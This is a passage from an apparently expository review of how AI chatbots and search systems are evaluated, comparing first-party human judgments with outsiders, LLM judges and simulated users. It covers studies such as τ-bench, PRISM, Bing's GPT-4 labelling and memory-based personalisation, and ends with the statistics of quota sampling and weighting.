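In the third stage, models wrote one answer using the facts that most annotators had considered relevant and another without them. The annotators thought 54.6% of the personalised answers were no better than the generic ones. Similarly, participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had no clear preference for answers built from their own memories.

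The annotators' average score was 3.18, on a scale where 3 means no preference and 5 means a strong preference for the personalised answer. The automatic judges averaged between 3.41 and 4.02. Several judges gave higher scores to answers that openly mentioned a fact about the user, with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning", but these mentions made little difference to the annotators. Models that often wrote such phrases also tended to score them higher when acting as judges, so a developer who uses similar models to write and score answers could end up with a chatbot that keeps reminding people what it has stored about them.

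The judges' ratings correlated with the annotators' average at between 0.11 and 0.38, while the annotators correlated with each other at only about 0.33. These figures aren't quite comparable, because an average of three people is easier to match than one person. Still, the best judges don't seem to have disagreed with the annotators much more than the annotators disagreed with one another. The judges' inflated scores are stronger evidence against them than the low correlations are.

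### More information or better judgment?

A judge can fail because it lacks information about the person or because it uses the information badly. Dong and colleagues' results suggest a lack of information, since people who read the same profiles did no better than GPT-4. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) provides clear evidence of bad use. It contains 403 synthetic scenarios in which a user's history should or shouldn't affect the next answer, and it tests whether models can spot answers that handle the history wrongly. The models had all the information they needed but often misjudged how it should affect the answer. When an answer neglected a preference that still applied, human annotators noticed 94.4% of the time, while the best model reported noticed 63.9% of the time. Marking the relevant parts of the conversation helped the models only slightly.

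Better models should reduce errors of this kind. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), a judge's agreement with the majority vote of human annotators rose from a kappa of 0.48 with GPT-5.4 to 0.59 with GPT-5.5. But a model can improve at predicting the majority vote and still be no better at predicting the votes of people who disagree with the majority.

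High agreement can also come from shared instructions. The judge in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reached a weighted kappa of 0.87 with two annotators who scored the same responses under identical guidelines. The judge evidently applied the guidelines much as people would, but this does not show whether the users would have agreed with them.

### Judges that learn from a person's past choices

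The best case for automatic judges of individual preference comes from giving them the person's earlier judgments. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness or harmlessness, choosing A, B or neutral. Each task had 21 annotators, who made 100 judgments each. They then watched recordings of their own sessions and explained their choices aloud. For each annotator, a language model received up to eight of these judgments, sometimes with the explanations, and predicted the annotator's choices on 60 new pairs.

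The configuration that He and colleagues recommend was right 58.1% of the time on harmlessness when given eight examples with explanations, compared with 48.2% for the same model without examples. On helpfulness, its accuracy rose from 50.0% to 55.8%. Random guessing among the three options would be right 33% of the time. Averaged over all models and settings, the gains were much smaller, at 2.8 and 1.4 points. Explanations helped most. Records of what annotators clicked on and how long they spent cost less to collect, but they often made predictions worse.

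Some of the improvement depended on using the annotator's own examples. Replacing them with another annotator's lowered average accuracy by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. Accuracy levelled off after about four examples. If a few explained choices are enough, a developer could plausibly ask every user for them.

However, the predictions weren't significantly better than always guessing the annotator's most common label, regardless of the responses. For someone who chooses "neutral" half the time, that guess is right half the time. This method is useless for improving a chatbot because it doesn't identify the better answer, but the comparison shows how little the model had learned about why people chose as they did. On pairs where an annotator disagreed with the majority, the model was right about 36% of the time, barely better than random guessing. He and colleagues didn't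 have annotators repeat their judgments, so it's unclear how much higher the accuracy could have been.

Annotators who often disagreed with others were harder to predict, as were those who often chose "neutral", especially on helpfulness. The public-opinion rule for medical decisions has the same weakness. A developer who replaces users with a language model judge will get the worst labels for the users whose preferences are hardest to guess by other means.

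PersonaJudge also needs first-party labels. It can get more use out of a small number of them, but the developer still has to collect new ones to check its predictions. He et al. took their conversations from an existing dataset, so the annotators judged answers to other people's questions. The study doesn't show that the method works for questions people ask for themselves.

### Simulated customers and real ones

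Two teams have tested simulated users by replacing them with people in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. A language model normally plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return a purchase, and the agent uses a database to help. The agent passes if the final state of the database is correct and the customer has received any information the task requires.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators attempt the same 165 airline and retail tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Most general-purpose simulators overstated this rate, producing success rates of up to 77.8%.

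The simulators were easier customers than people. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o, which was also polite about three times as often. A simulator might open with a name, email address, order number and purchase date, while a person would just ask for help with a return. When something went wrong, people complained, while simulators tended to try another approach. Four models trained to imitate users or sound human produced lower success rates than people did, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble following the role-play instructions. One model sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

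Simulators also rated the agent generously. GPT-5.1 rated it as more human-like than participants did, by 55% of the length of the scale, and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again. But it rated task completion slightly lower than participants did, so a developer can't correct its ratings by subtracting the same amount from each.

The benchmark's own pass/fail result is also a poor guide to satisfaction. Participants thought 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures were successful. Some participants may not have noticed that the agent recorded the wrong thing, because they couldn't see the database.

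Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, looked at which tasks simulators get wrong, and for whom. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 retail tasks at six levels of difficulty. To set the levels, they ran each task five times with a simulated customer and counted the successes, from none to five. They then measured the average gap between people and simulators:

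$$\text{error} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i \,\big| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \big|$$

Here $s_i$ is the agent's success rate at level $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of human conversations at that level. For American participants the error was 15.1 percentage points. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people. In all four countries, simulators also overestimated success on the easiest tasks.

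Part of this pattern was inevitable, because the human success rate could not fall below 0% on tasks that always failed in simulation or rise above 100% on tasks that always succeeded. The overestimate at the 60% level is more informative because the error could have gone either way. Across all six levels, simulated success averages 50% by design, and the American average was 45.2%. So a simulator can get the overall score nearly right while being badly wrong about individual tasks.

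The error also depended on whom the simulator stood in for. Among Americans, it was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent itself succeeded less often with the second group (39.4% compared with 50.6%), and a test with one generic simulated customer would have missed this difference. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the error was smallest for speakers of Standard American English (13.0) and largest for Indian participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English (both 18.9).

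Simulators can also lead developers to fix the wrong problems. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones, and judged who was at fault in each. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated conversations, compared with 24.5% of the real ones. Most failures with real customers began when the customer misunderstood or left out something, which a real service has to cope with.

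Attempts to improve simulators with better instructions have had mixed results so far. Seshadri and colleagues reduced some of the gaps between simulators and people by telling the simulators to be less polite. A prompt that Zhou and colleagues based on their own findings made some behaviours more realistic but lowered the simulator's overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Switching to a more capable model didn't reliably help either, except within OpenAI's GPT series.

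Simulators may still be useful for ranking options, even when their absolute numbers are wrong. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared simulated users with a published study of when people rely on an AI's answer or look it up themselves. In their probability-based test, the closest model was off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Another was off by 30.9 points but put the 15 experimental conditions in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Much of that agreement came from the obvious tendency of people to rely more on answers that sound certain. When predicting the subtler differences in reliance between subjects such as maths and law, both models did worse than a rule that assumes no difference. Wang and Hu tested only older open models, and simulators with more information may do better, since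 agents built from interviews with real people can reproduce some of those people's survey answers.

Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare many agents cheaply, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. This seems sensible, but the people in both τ-bench studies were also acting. They followed written instructions about what to buy, return or rebook, and lost nothing if the agent got it wrong. A customer with a real flight to catch might be less patient, or might accept a solution that the instructions didn't allow for.

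## Does it matter whose question is being answered?

The participants in both τ-bench studies carried out tasks that were not their own. Web search has a similar problem, because professional judges of search results have rarely typed the queries themselves. Someone who searches for "dog day afternoon meaning" may be curious about the phrase or about the film of that name, and a hired judge has to guess which. Search researchers have spent decades measuring how much these guesses matter.

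### Google's test with owners and outsiders

Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, directly compared judgments by query owners and non-owners. Seven times over 19 weeks, they invited a large pool of paid assessors in the United States to look through their own Google histories and submit one query they had made for personal reasons. The assessors submitted 23,530 queries in total.

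In six experiments, the assessors then saw a query with two lists of ten results side by side. They picked the list they would prefer if they had issued the query, or said they had no preference. Each query went to its owner and to five other assessors chosen at random. Nothing on the screen showed whether a query was the assessor's own, so owners could recognise theirs only from memory. The same people served as owners and outsiders, so a difference in skill can't explain the results.

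Chouldechova and Mease also needed to know which list was better. They assumed that Google's ranking is, on average, better than a rearranged version of it, and built the lists for the first five experiments accordingly. The table shows the lists and how many assessors would be needed to show a statistically significant preference for the better list.

| | Better list | Worse list | Owners needed | Outsiders needed | Saving |
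|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google's result 1, then 12 to 20 | Result 1, then 42 to 50 | 19 | 24 | 21% |
| 2 | Results 1 to 10 | The same, but with two of results 2 to 5 swapped with two of results 6 to 10 | 191 | 322 | 41% |
| 3 | Results 1 to 10 | The same, but with results 11 and 12 inserted in second and third place | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| 4 | Result 1, then 12 to 20 | The same, but with result 21 inserted in fifth place | 1,381 | 1,545 | 11% |
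| 5 | Results 1 to 10 | Results 1 to 10 for the query without its third word | 24 | 43 | 44% |

An assessor scored +1 for choosing the better list, −1 for choosing the worse one and 0 for no preference. Owners had a higher average score than non-owners in all five experiments, but the difference never exceeded 0.05 and was significant only in experiments 1, 2 and 5. In experiment 1, owners differed mainly in having no preference less often. In experiment 5, which used only queries of five or more words, they chose the worse list less often.

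Owners had already seen Google's results for their queries, so they might have preferred the better list because it looked familiar. Experiment 1 guards against this because, below the first result, neither list resembled what Google would have shown them. In experiment 3, one list was Google's actual top ten, so familiarity should have helped owners, but they had almost no advantage. Familiarity therefore probably explains little of the overall result.

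The assumption about Google's ranking is a harder problem. An owner who had a good reason to prefer the "worse" list counted as wrong, so the experiments may understate how much owners know about their own needs.

The sixth experiment tested a change that Google was considering. Outsiders disliked it, while owners were roughly neutral, which was closer to how users had responded in live traffic. Chouldechova and Mease took this as evidence in favour of owners, but they gave no details of the change or the traffic data, so it's hard to judge how strong this evidence is.

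### How many judges a comparison needs

The numbers of assessors in the table follow from a short calculation. Let $\bar{x}$ be the average score and $n$ the number of assessors, each judging one query. The 95% confidence interval for the average is

$$\bar{x} \pm \frac{C}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad C = 1.96 \times \text{standard deviation of the scores}$$

The preference is significant if the whole interval lies above zero, which requires $\bar{x} > C/\sqrt{n}$. Rearranging gives

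$$n > \frac{C^2}{\bar{x}^2}$$

Suppose 40% of outsiders choose the better list, 30% choose the worse one and 30% have no preference. Their average score is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.83, so $C$ is 1.63 and the study needs 266 outsiders. If the split among owners is 42%, 28% and 30%, their average is 0.14 and the study needs 134 owners, about half as many.

The calculation squares the average, so a small advantage matters most when the two lists are nearly equal. If outsiders already averaged 0.30, the same 0.04 lead would reduce the number of assessors needed by only about a quarter.

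These are minimum numbers. A study with 266 outsiders would reach significance only about half the time, because its average would fall below 0.10 as often as above it. Reaching significance 80% of the time takes about twice as many people, whether they are owners or outsiders, so the percentage saved stays the same. The rule also leaves out the cost of finding owners. In experiment 2, owners would be cheaper only if each of their judgments cost less than about 1.7 times as much as an outsider's.

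### Low agreement, stable rankings

Other search researchers have concluded that it hardly matters who judges. Most of their evidence comes from test collections, which consist of documents, search topics, and judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. The best-known collections come from TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US standards agency, NIST.

Voorhees (2000), *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested whether a different judge would change which search system scores best. For 48 topics, NIST had three independent sets of judgments, one from the topic's author and two from other assessors. The judges often disagreed, and two judges agreed on only around 40% of the documents that at least one of them considered relevant. But different judges' labels ranked the search systems almost identically, with an average Kendall's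 tau of 0.938, according to NIST. Tau is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so changing the judge reversed about 3% of pairs.

In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a newer TREC collection with 43 queries from Bing's logs. Unlike traditional TREC topics, these queries had no written explanation of what their author wanted. Eight search researchers relabelled a sample of the documents, with two researchers per query. Agreement among the original judge and the two new ones was poor, with a kappa between 0.17 and 0.28 on a four-grade scale. Even so, rankings based only on the new labels had an average tau of 0.88 with the original ranking, so about 6% of pairs changed order.

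Both findings can hold because, as with the film assessors, many errors cancel out in an average. They still shrink the gap between two systems, though. Suppose outsiders reverse the owner's verdict on a share $e$ of documents, regardless of which system found them. If owners would accept a share $p$ of a system's results, outsiders accept $p(1-e) + (1-p)e$. The gap between two systems is then

$$\text{gap measured by outsiders} = (1-2e) \times \text{gap measured by owners}$$

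If outsiders reverse 30% of verdicts, a system that scores 60% with owners scores 54% with outsiders, and one that scores 50% still scores 50%. The gap shrinks from ten points to four, but the better system stays ahead.

This also reconciles the TREC results with Google's. By the sample-size rule, detecting a gap that has shrunk to 40% of its original size takes about six times as many judgments. That increase matters a great deal to a company testing a small change to a system that already works well, but hardly at all to researchers using a collection to compare dozens of systems of very different quality.

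Errors that favour one system are again the exception. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, give the example of judges who don't realise that a searcher wants to reach a particular website. They give a search engine no credit for finding that site, and collecting more labels from them won't correct the error.

In Parry and colleagues' study, systems that used large language models or had learned from them changed rank the most. The researchers also scored the annotators as if they were search systems, by sorting documents by the new labels and grading that ranking against the original labels. The annotators scored about 0.81 out of 1, and the best existing systems score between 0.78 and 0.80. A system that scores much higher than the annotators may just have learned how the original judges interpreted the queries.

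It also matters which outsiders do the judging. Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, distinguished three types of judge: gold judges, who wrote the topic and are experts in the task; silver judges, who are experts but didn't write the topic; and bronze judges, who aren't experts and didn't write the topic. Agreement between the groups was low, but silver judges agreed with gold judges more than bronze judges did, so expertise seems to make up for part of what outsiders don't know.

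Bronze judges also differ among themselves. In a 2023 study, *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*, Sakai, Tao and colleagues wrote 50 search topics that reflected their own interests and judged the results themselves. University students and professional labellers judged the same pages. On the 25 topics where everyone saw the pages in the same order, the professionals' labels ranked 18 search systems much as the researchers' labels did, with a tau of 0.74 (a standard measure of agreement between rankings). For the students' labels, tau was 0.49, which means that about a quarter of the pairs of systems were reversed. The professionals spent about 41 seconds on a page and the students 21, so care may explain some of the difference. Both tau values are quite uncertain because there were so few topics and systems, but they suggest that rankings can depend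 on which group of bronze judges provides the labels.

### When the aim is to model one person

Stable rankings do little to help a developer predict what a particular person will prefer. One query in Parry and colleagues' study was "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder). One annotator imagined a searcher who wanted to know how the condition would affect a brother or sister. The other rejected nearly every document, because they imagined a searcher who already knew the medical terms and needed only the specific types linked to cerebral palsy.

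If the first reading is wrong, it lowers every search system's score, but their order may not change. A model that is supposed to learn this searcher's preferences, however, will learn the wrong ones. Adding annotators would only reveal the most popular reading. Averaging over many people's questions removes the individual differences that a personalised model has to learn. A single user may also supply only a few dozen questions, too few for random errors to average out.

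Chouldechova and Mease expected owners' advantage to grow as search engines personalised their results, perhaps until outsiders' judgments became useless for many experiments. They didn't test this, since everyone in their study saw unpersonalised results.

Outsiders judge relevance better when the person searching explains what they want. In *A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics* (Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues, 2016), 20 people, mostly staff and students at the University of Sheffield, described searches they had recently done or were about to do. They used about 86 words on average to explain why they wanted the information and what would count as relevant. They then judged web pages for their own searches and for other people's.

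On 16 topics with five outsiders each, the outsiders matched the owner's yes-or-no verdict 79% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 84% for questions with a single clear answer and 75% for open-ended ones. All the outsiders had a written explanation, so it isn't clear how much of their success came from that and how much from the choice of topics. A majority vote of the five outsiders also matched the owner 79% of the time, so voting helped even less than it had with the film assessors.

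The explanations also left things out. Some owners considered whether a page told them anything new, which an outsider couldn't judge without knowing what the owner had already read. A user deciding whether to move for a job could write a paragraph about their situation and still forget to mention that they had already talked to their family.

### Owners make mistakes too

Sakai and colleagues, who were themselves the owners, noticed that outsiders accepted more pages than they did. To check whether the outsiders were wrong, they judged 218 pages again. The owner had marked each of these pages as irrelevant, while one outsider had marked it as highly relevant and the other as at least relevant.

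The owners reversed 102 of these rejections (46.8%), and now considered 34 of those 102 items highly relevant. Many of their notes amounted to "I don't know why I missed this". Owners varied a lot. One reversed 2 of 15 rejections, and another reversed 27 of 34.

These pages were the most likely to contain mistakes, so the figure doesn't mean that owners are wrong about half the time. The 102 reversals are about 3% of the 3,537 pages that the owners had rejected on those topics, though the owners didn't recheck the rest. The second round also made it easier to say yes, because owners had about 9 pages per topic to look at instead of about 207, and they knew that both outsiders had accepted each page they were rechecking. Some reversals may reflect deference to the outsiders or ordinary inconsistency. Researchers can measure inconsistency by having people repeat judgments without telling them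 what others decided.

The owners stood by their other 116 rejections after a second look, even though two outsiders had independently given each page high marks. A majority vote would have overruled the owner in all 218 cases and been wrong in more than half of them. When outsiders disagree with the owner, it would be better to ask the owner again, ideally mixing in some undisputed items so that the owner can't tell which labels are in doubt.

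### Invented questions and volunteered ones

When a researcher writes the questions, anyone can provide labels, but no participant has the need behind the question, so nobody can say which reading of an ambiguous question is right or whether an answer solved the problem. People also behave differently when a task isn't their own. Chouldechova and Mease cite an earlier study in which participants spent a different amount of time and made a different number of queries on their own searches than on assigned ones.

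Researchers also tend to write questions that suit the test. Sakai and colleagues drew their topics from real interests, but checked in advance that the collection contained at least one relevant page for each. This makes sense for comparing search systems, since a topic with no relevant pages can't reveal differences between them. But people often ask questions that have no good answer, and a test without such questions can't show how a system handles them.

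Taking questions from a company's logs solves this problem, but as Chouldechova and Mease point out, researchers usually can't track down the people behind logged queries and ask them to judge the results. They have to find willing participants first and then collect questions from them. Studies in which participants write their own chatbot prompts do the same.

Volunteers don't share a random sample of what they ask, however. The queries that Google's assessors submitted had about half the usual rate of spelling errors, judging by how often they triggered Google's automatic correction. Chouldechova and Mease suggest that people who mistype a query often search again with the right spelling, and then submit the corrected version. With a log, researchers can choose the first, last or a random query from each session, but they have much less control over which queries volunteers submit.

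The assessors knew that strangers would judge their queries, and the instructions discouraged them from sharing anything highly personal or confidential, so there were probably also too few queries about illness, debt or relationships. The comparison between owners and outsiders is still fair, because both groups judged the same queries. But private questions often depend on circumstances that only the owner knows, so the study may have missed the cases where owners have the greatest advantage.

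Owners also have to stay available. Between 39% and 55% of the queries in each experiment received judgments from both the owner and at least one outsider. In a longer study, more owners drop out, and nobody can replace them as judges of their own queries.

### Searchers' labels at Bing

Microsoft used first-party labels without needing one for every search result. Thomas and colleagues report that Bing collected feedback from employees and contractors during their normal searches, and from members of the public. Searchers marked results as good, neutral or bad at or near the time they needed the information. By 2023 their feedback had produced about 2.5 million pairs of a preferred and a less preferred result, in about ten languages and from about fifty countries.

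Microsoft used these pairs to choose an automatic judge. It tried different models and prompts, kept the combination that best matched the searchers' preferences, and used it to label results in bulk. The table compares the chosen judge, which used OpenAI's GPT-4, with the people Microsoft had employed for the same work.

| Who labelled the results | Accuracy relative to typical crowd workers | Cost relative to typical crowd workers |
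|---|---|---|
| Microsoft employees, mostly specialists in search metrics | +24% | 8 times |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 times |
| GPT-4 with the chosen prompt | +28% | One-twentieth |

Microsoft needed the searchers' labels to tell whether GPT-4 or its crowd workers were right when they disagreed. It also needed them to choose a prompt, because it couldn't reliably pick a good one by reading it. In a separate test on TREC data, Thomas and colleagues reworded part of one prompt in 42 ways with roughly the same meaning, and agreement with the topic authors ranged from a kappa of 0.50 to 0.72. When they used half of the labels to pick the best of 32 prompt designs, that design also beat the most basic one on the other half in all 1,000 random splits.

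Retraining parts of Bing's ranking system on the automatic labels improved its results about as much as six months of ordinary work would. Automatic judges did much worse at predicting what users of MyScholarQA would dislike, but Bing's task was easier. Most of what makes a web page useful for a search is visible in the page and the query, and Thomas and colleagues note that their topics didn't require personal information. Bing's test set also included descriptions of what searchers were looking for. Thomas and colleagues expect the labels to be less accurate for queries taken straight from the logs, which lack these descriptions.

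## How are labels collected from recruited participants?

Microsoft could ask searchers for feedback because it runs the search engine they use. Most academic researchers have no such product, so they often recruit through an online panel, a company's list of people who have signed up for paid studies. They first decide whose preferences they want to know, often setting quotas for traits such as age and country. Participants supply questions, one or more models answer them, and the participants choose between the answers and sometimes give reasons. The researchers link each participant's choices to a profile of that person, check the data and often publish it.

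PRISM and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* both followed these steps. PRISM aimed for a wide range of people, while *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* collected much more detail about a small number of people.

### PRISM: 1,500 people and 21 models

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) wanted preferences from a broader group than the few dozen contractors who labeled datasets such as InstructGPT's. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 fluent English speakers through Prolific, a panel company. For the US and UK, they used Prolific's samples matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, with at least 300 people in each. Elsewhere, they ran separate studies for individual countries, because people from a few countries would probably have filled most of an open study. They offered up to 100 places in each of these countries and balanced men and women where they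 could.

Participants first completed a survey in which they gave their age, religion, education and other background details, described their values, and wrote a short set of instructions for how an AI model should behave. Most then had six conversations: two about any topic they chose, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community.

Up to four of the 21 models answered each opening message. Participants rated every answer on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 that participants couldn't see. The conversation continued with the top-rated model, which gave two answers per turn for the participant to rate. Afterwards, participants rated possible reasons for their choice, such as how well written the answer was, and commented in their own words.

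The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour. It produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers. The researchers estimated that participants cost £14,850, or about 22 pence per rating, excluding the researchers' own time.

A slider records how much better a participant finds one answer than another, and researchers can convert its scores into a ranking later. But one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 90. Kirk and colleagues concluded that it might have been better to have participants rank the answers, or both rate and rank them.

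PRISM required participants to write their own questions, and its instructions strongly affected what they asked. Participants discussed abortion, gender identity and the Israel–Palestine conflict when asked for controversial conversations, and asked more about recipes, travel and popular culture when they could choose any topic. The model zephyr-7b ranked high in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Two-thirds of the planned conversations were about values or controversies, so a developer choosing a model for everyday use should be careful with PRISM's overall ranking.

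### The memory study: questions people had already asked

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the researchers needed participants' past ChatGPT questions and some personal background, but didn't want to collect whole chat histories. They had participants extract the material themselves:

1. The participant copied a long prompt into their own ChatGPT account. It told ChatGPT to write a profile based on past conversations and stored memories, covering topics such as work, food and daily routine. ChatGPT had to leave out names, addresses, employers and similar details, and mark its guesses as guesses.
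2. The same prompt requested a list of recent questions. ChatGPT had to work backwards from the newest conversation and copy only the first message of each. It had to skip messages that depended on an attachment or earlier context, or that contained a lot of identifying information. (The paper describes a pool of 100 questions per participant, but the prompt it prints asks for 30.)
3. The participant checked and edited the profile, then typed or dictated specific events from the past month, with a target of 30.
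4. For each question, software selected the nine most similar memories. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then wrote one answer with those memories and one without.
5. The researchers kept 15 pairs per participant in which the memories had made a substantial difference. The participant chose between the answers on a five-point scale, from "A much better" to "B much better".

The researchers' servers received the profiles, events and questions, but not the full histories or attachments. The models that wrote the answers also received the selected memories. Because the researchers had no chat histories to compare the extracts with, they had to rely on ChatGPT to follow the prompt and on participants to notice mistakes.

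The extraction rules also limited which questions could be included. The study has no follow-up messages, where a chatbot's knowledge of the user may matter most, and it probably lacks many sensitive questions.

The task took about 30 minutes and paid $14 an hour. The researchers collected 972 judgments, not counting the later repeats, and removed 151 for incomplete answers, failed attention checks or other unusual behaviour. That left 821 judgments from 87 people.

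One participant asked when to set aside time for a presentation due the next day. The answer written with memories suggested noon, because the profile described the participant as most productive then. The participant rated the generic answer much better but gave no reason, as explanations were optional.

### What participants preferred, and how well models predicted it

The researchers varied how strongly they told the models to use the memories. The conservative prompt was to use a memory only if it would meaningfully improve the answer, the ordinary prompt was to use memories where relevant, and the aggressive prompt was to look for connections to the user's life in every answer.

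| Participants' choice | Conservative prompt | Ordinary prompt | Aggressive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with memories | 43.3% | 38.7% | 34.6% |
| Answer without memories | 40.6% | 41.9% | 49.3% |
| About the same | 16.1% | 19.4% | 16.2% |

Under the ordinary prompt, the overall result was nearly a tie, but the models differed greatly. Participants preferred answers with memories to answers without them by 48.1% to 36.5% for Claude and by 44.1% to 34.9% for GPT-5.2. For Gemini, they preferred answers without memories by 59.5% to 30.7%. So the value of the memories seems to depend a lot on how a model uses them.

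These percentages apply to questions for which memories changed the answer substantially, and such questions may be uncommon in everyday use. Participants also knew from the instructions that the answers differed in their use of memory. They couldn't see which answer was which, but knowing about the difference may have made them pay more attention to personal details than they normally would.

The researchers then trained a logistic regression to predict participants' choices from how the two answers differed on features such as length, number of headings, and whether an answer assumed more about the user than the question justified. The model was right 72.8% of the time, compared with 59.6% for an automatic judge that had a list of criteria and 58.1% for one without. Always choosing the answer without memories would have been right 55.0% of the time.

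All four figures come from the 291 pairs in which participants thought one answer was much better, so accuracy on closer choices would probably be lower. The judge without criteria overrated personalisation. With its verdicts from both presentation orders combined, it chose the answer with memories 67.2% of the time, compared with 45.0% for participants.

The researchers tested their model only on people whose labels weren't in its training data. The model can't have learned those people's individual tastes, so its advantage must come from preferences that many participants shared. Headings and length were the two features with the most weight. First-party labels helped mainly by correcting the judge's estimate of what the average user prefers, which is useful but more modest than personalisation.

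### What quotas can and cannot represent

A quota fixes how many people of a certain kind take part, but not which ones. If a fifth of a population is over 65, researchers can make sure that a fifth of their sample is too, but those participants will still be people who joined a panel, noticed the study and wanted to do it. In a random sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, which lets researchers calculate how far the result is likely to be from the truth. In a quota sample those chances are unknown, so researchers can't make the same calculation.

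Quotas ensure that each group has enough people to compare with the others. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK, with quotas for 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation in each country. Participants sent the same messages to two of 28 models and chose the one they preferred. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. In the UK, Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked second among people aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 or over.

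Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of participants matters. Some of the movement must also be noise, since many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But noise should have affected the ethnic and political groups about as much, so the larger effect of age is probably real.

A sample that matches the population on each trait separately can still have the wrong proportions of people with particular combinations of traits. Kirk and colleagues compared PRISM's US sample with the census and found too many white, middle-aged people. They corrected this by leaving out some participants, which reduced the usable US sample from 297 to 230 and the UK sample from 283 to 243. Every group was then within about 7 percentage points of its census share. They couldn't add people they had never recruited, such as Asian women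 aged 45 to 54. In a sample of 300, the census share of some combinations comes to less than one person.

### Weighting

Researchers can also keep every participant but give some more weight than others. A participant's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

Suppose a study has 80 participants under 55 and 20 who are older, while the population is 60% younger and 40% older. Younger participants get a weight of 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, and older ones get 0.40/0.20 = 2. If 70% of the younger participants and 40% of the older ones prefer answer A, the unweighted result is 64%. The weighted result is

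$$0.60 \times 70\% + 0.40 \times 40\% = 58\%$$

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends heavily on 20 people. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{100^2}{80 \times 0.75^2 + 20 \times 2^2} = 80$$

The study's 100 participants therefore provide about as much information as 80 would in a sample that needed no weights.

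Weights can't correct for differences within a group. If only 25% of older people in the whole population prefer A, the true figure is 52%, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake.

Petrova and colleagues apply census weights to the models' scores. Each chatbot $i$ has a baseline score $\theta_i$ and an adjustment $u_{i,g}$ for each group $g$, which is positive if that group likes the chatbot more than others do. Its score for the population is

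$$\theta_i^{\text{pop}} = \theta_i + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\left(\sum_{g \in \text{age}} w_g u_{i,g} + \sum_{g \in \text{ethnicity}} w_g u_{i,g} + \sum_{g \in \text{politics}} w_g u_{i,g}\right)$$

where $w_g$ is the group's share of the population. This assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics simply add up. If young conservatives had tastes that neither young people nor conservatives share in general, the formula would miss them. It also doesn't correct for gender or education.

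### More people, or more labels from each?

With a fixed budget, researchers can get a few labels from many people or many labels from a few. Labels from the same person tend to resemble each other, so a second label from one participant says less about the population than a first label from someone new. If $n$ people give $m$ labels each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two labels from the same person, the labels are worth about as much as

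$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

labels from different people. The table applies this to 1,000 labels, with an invented correlation of 0.2. The margins of error are for 95% confidence, on a choice where opinion is evenly split.

| Design | Equivalent labels from different people | Margin for the population | Margin for one participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, 1 label each | 1,000 | ±3 points | No useful estimate |
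| 100 people, 10 labels each | 357 | ±5 points | ±31 points |
| 20 people, 50 labels each | 93 | ±10 points | ±14 points |

A developer choosing one model for everyone should recruit as many people as possible. Kirk and colleagues tested this by drawing groups of 10 to 100 people from PRISM's US and UK samples and letting each group pick its favourite model. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the full sample rated lower. The group's make-up also mattered. In the US, groups of 100 white people seemed to choose slightly better for the average participant than representative groups, but worse for participants who weren't white.

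Modeling individuals requires more labels from each person. PRISM has about 49 ratings for each person who completed a conversation. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider the dataset too small to model individual participants well.

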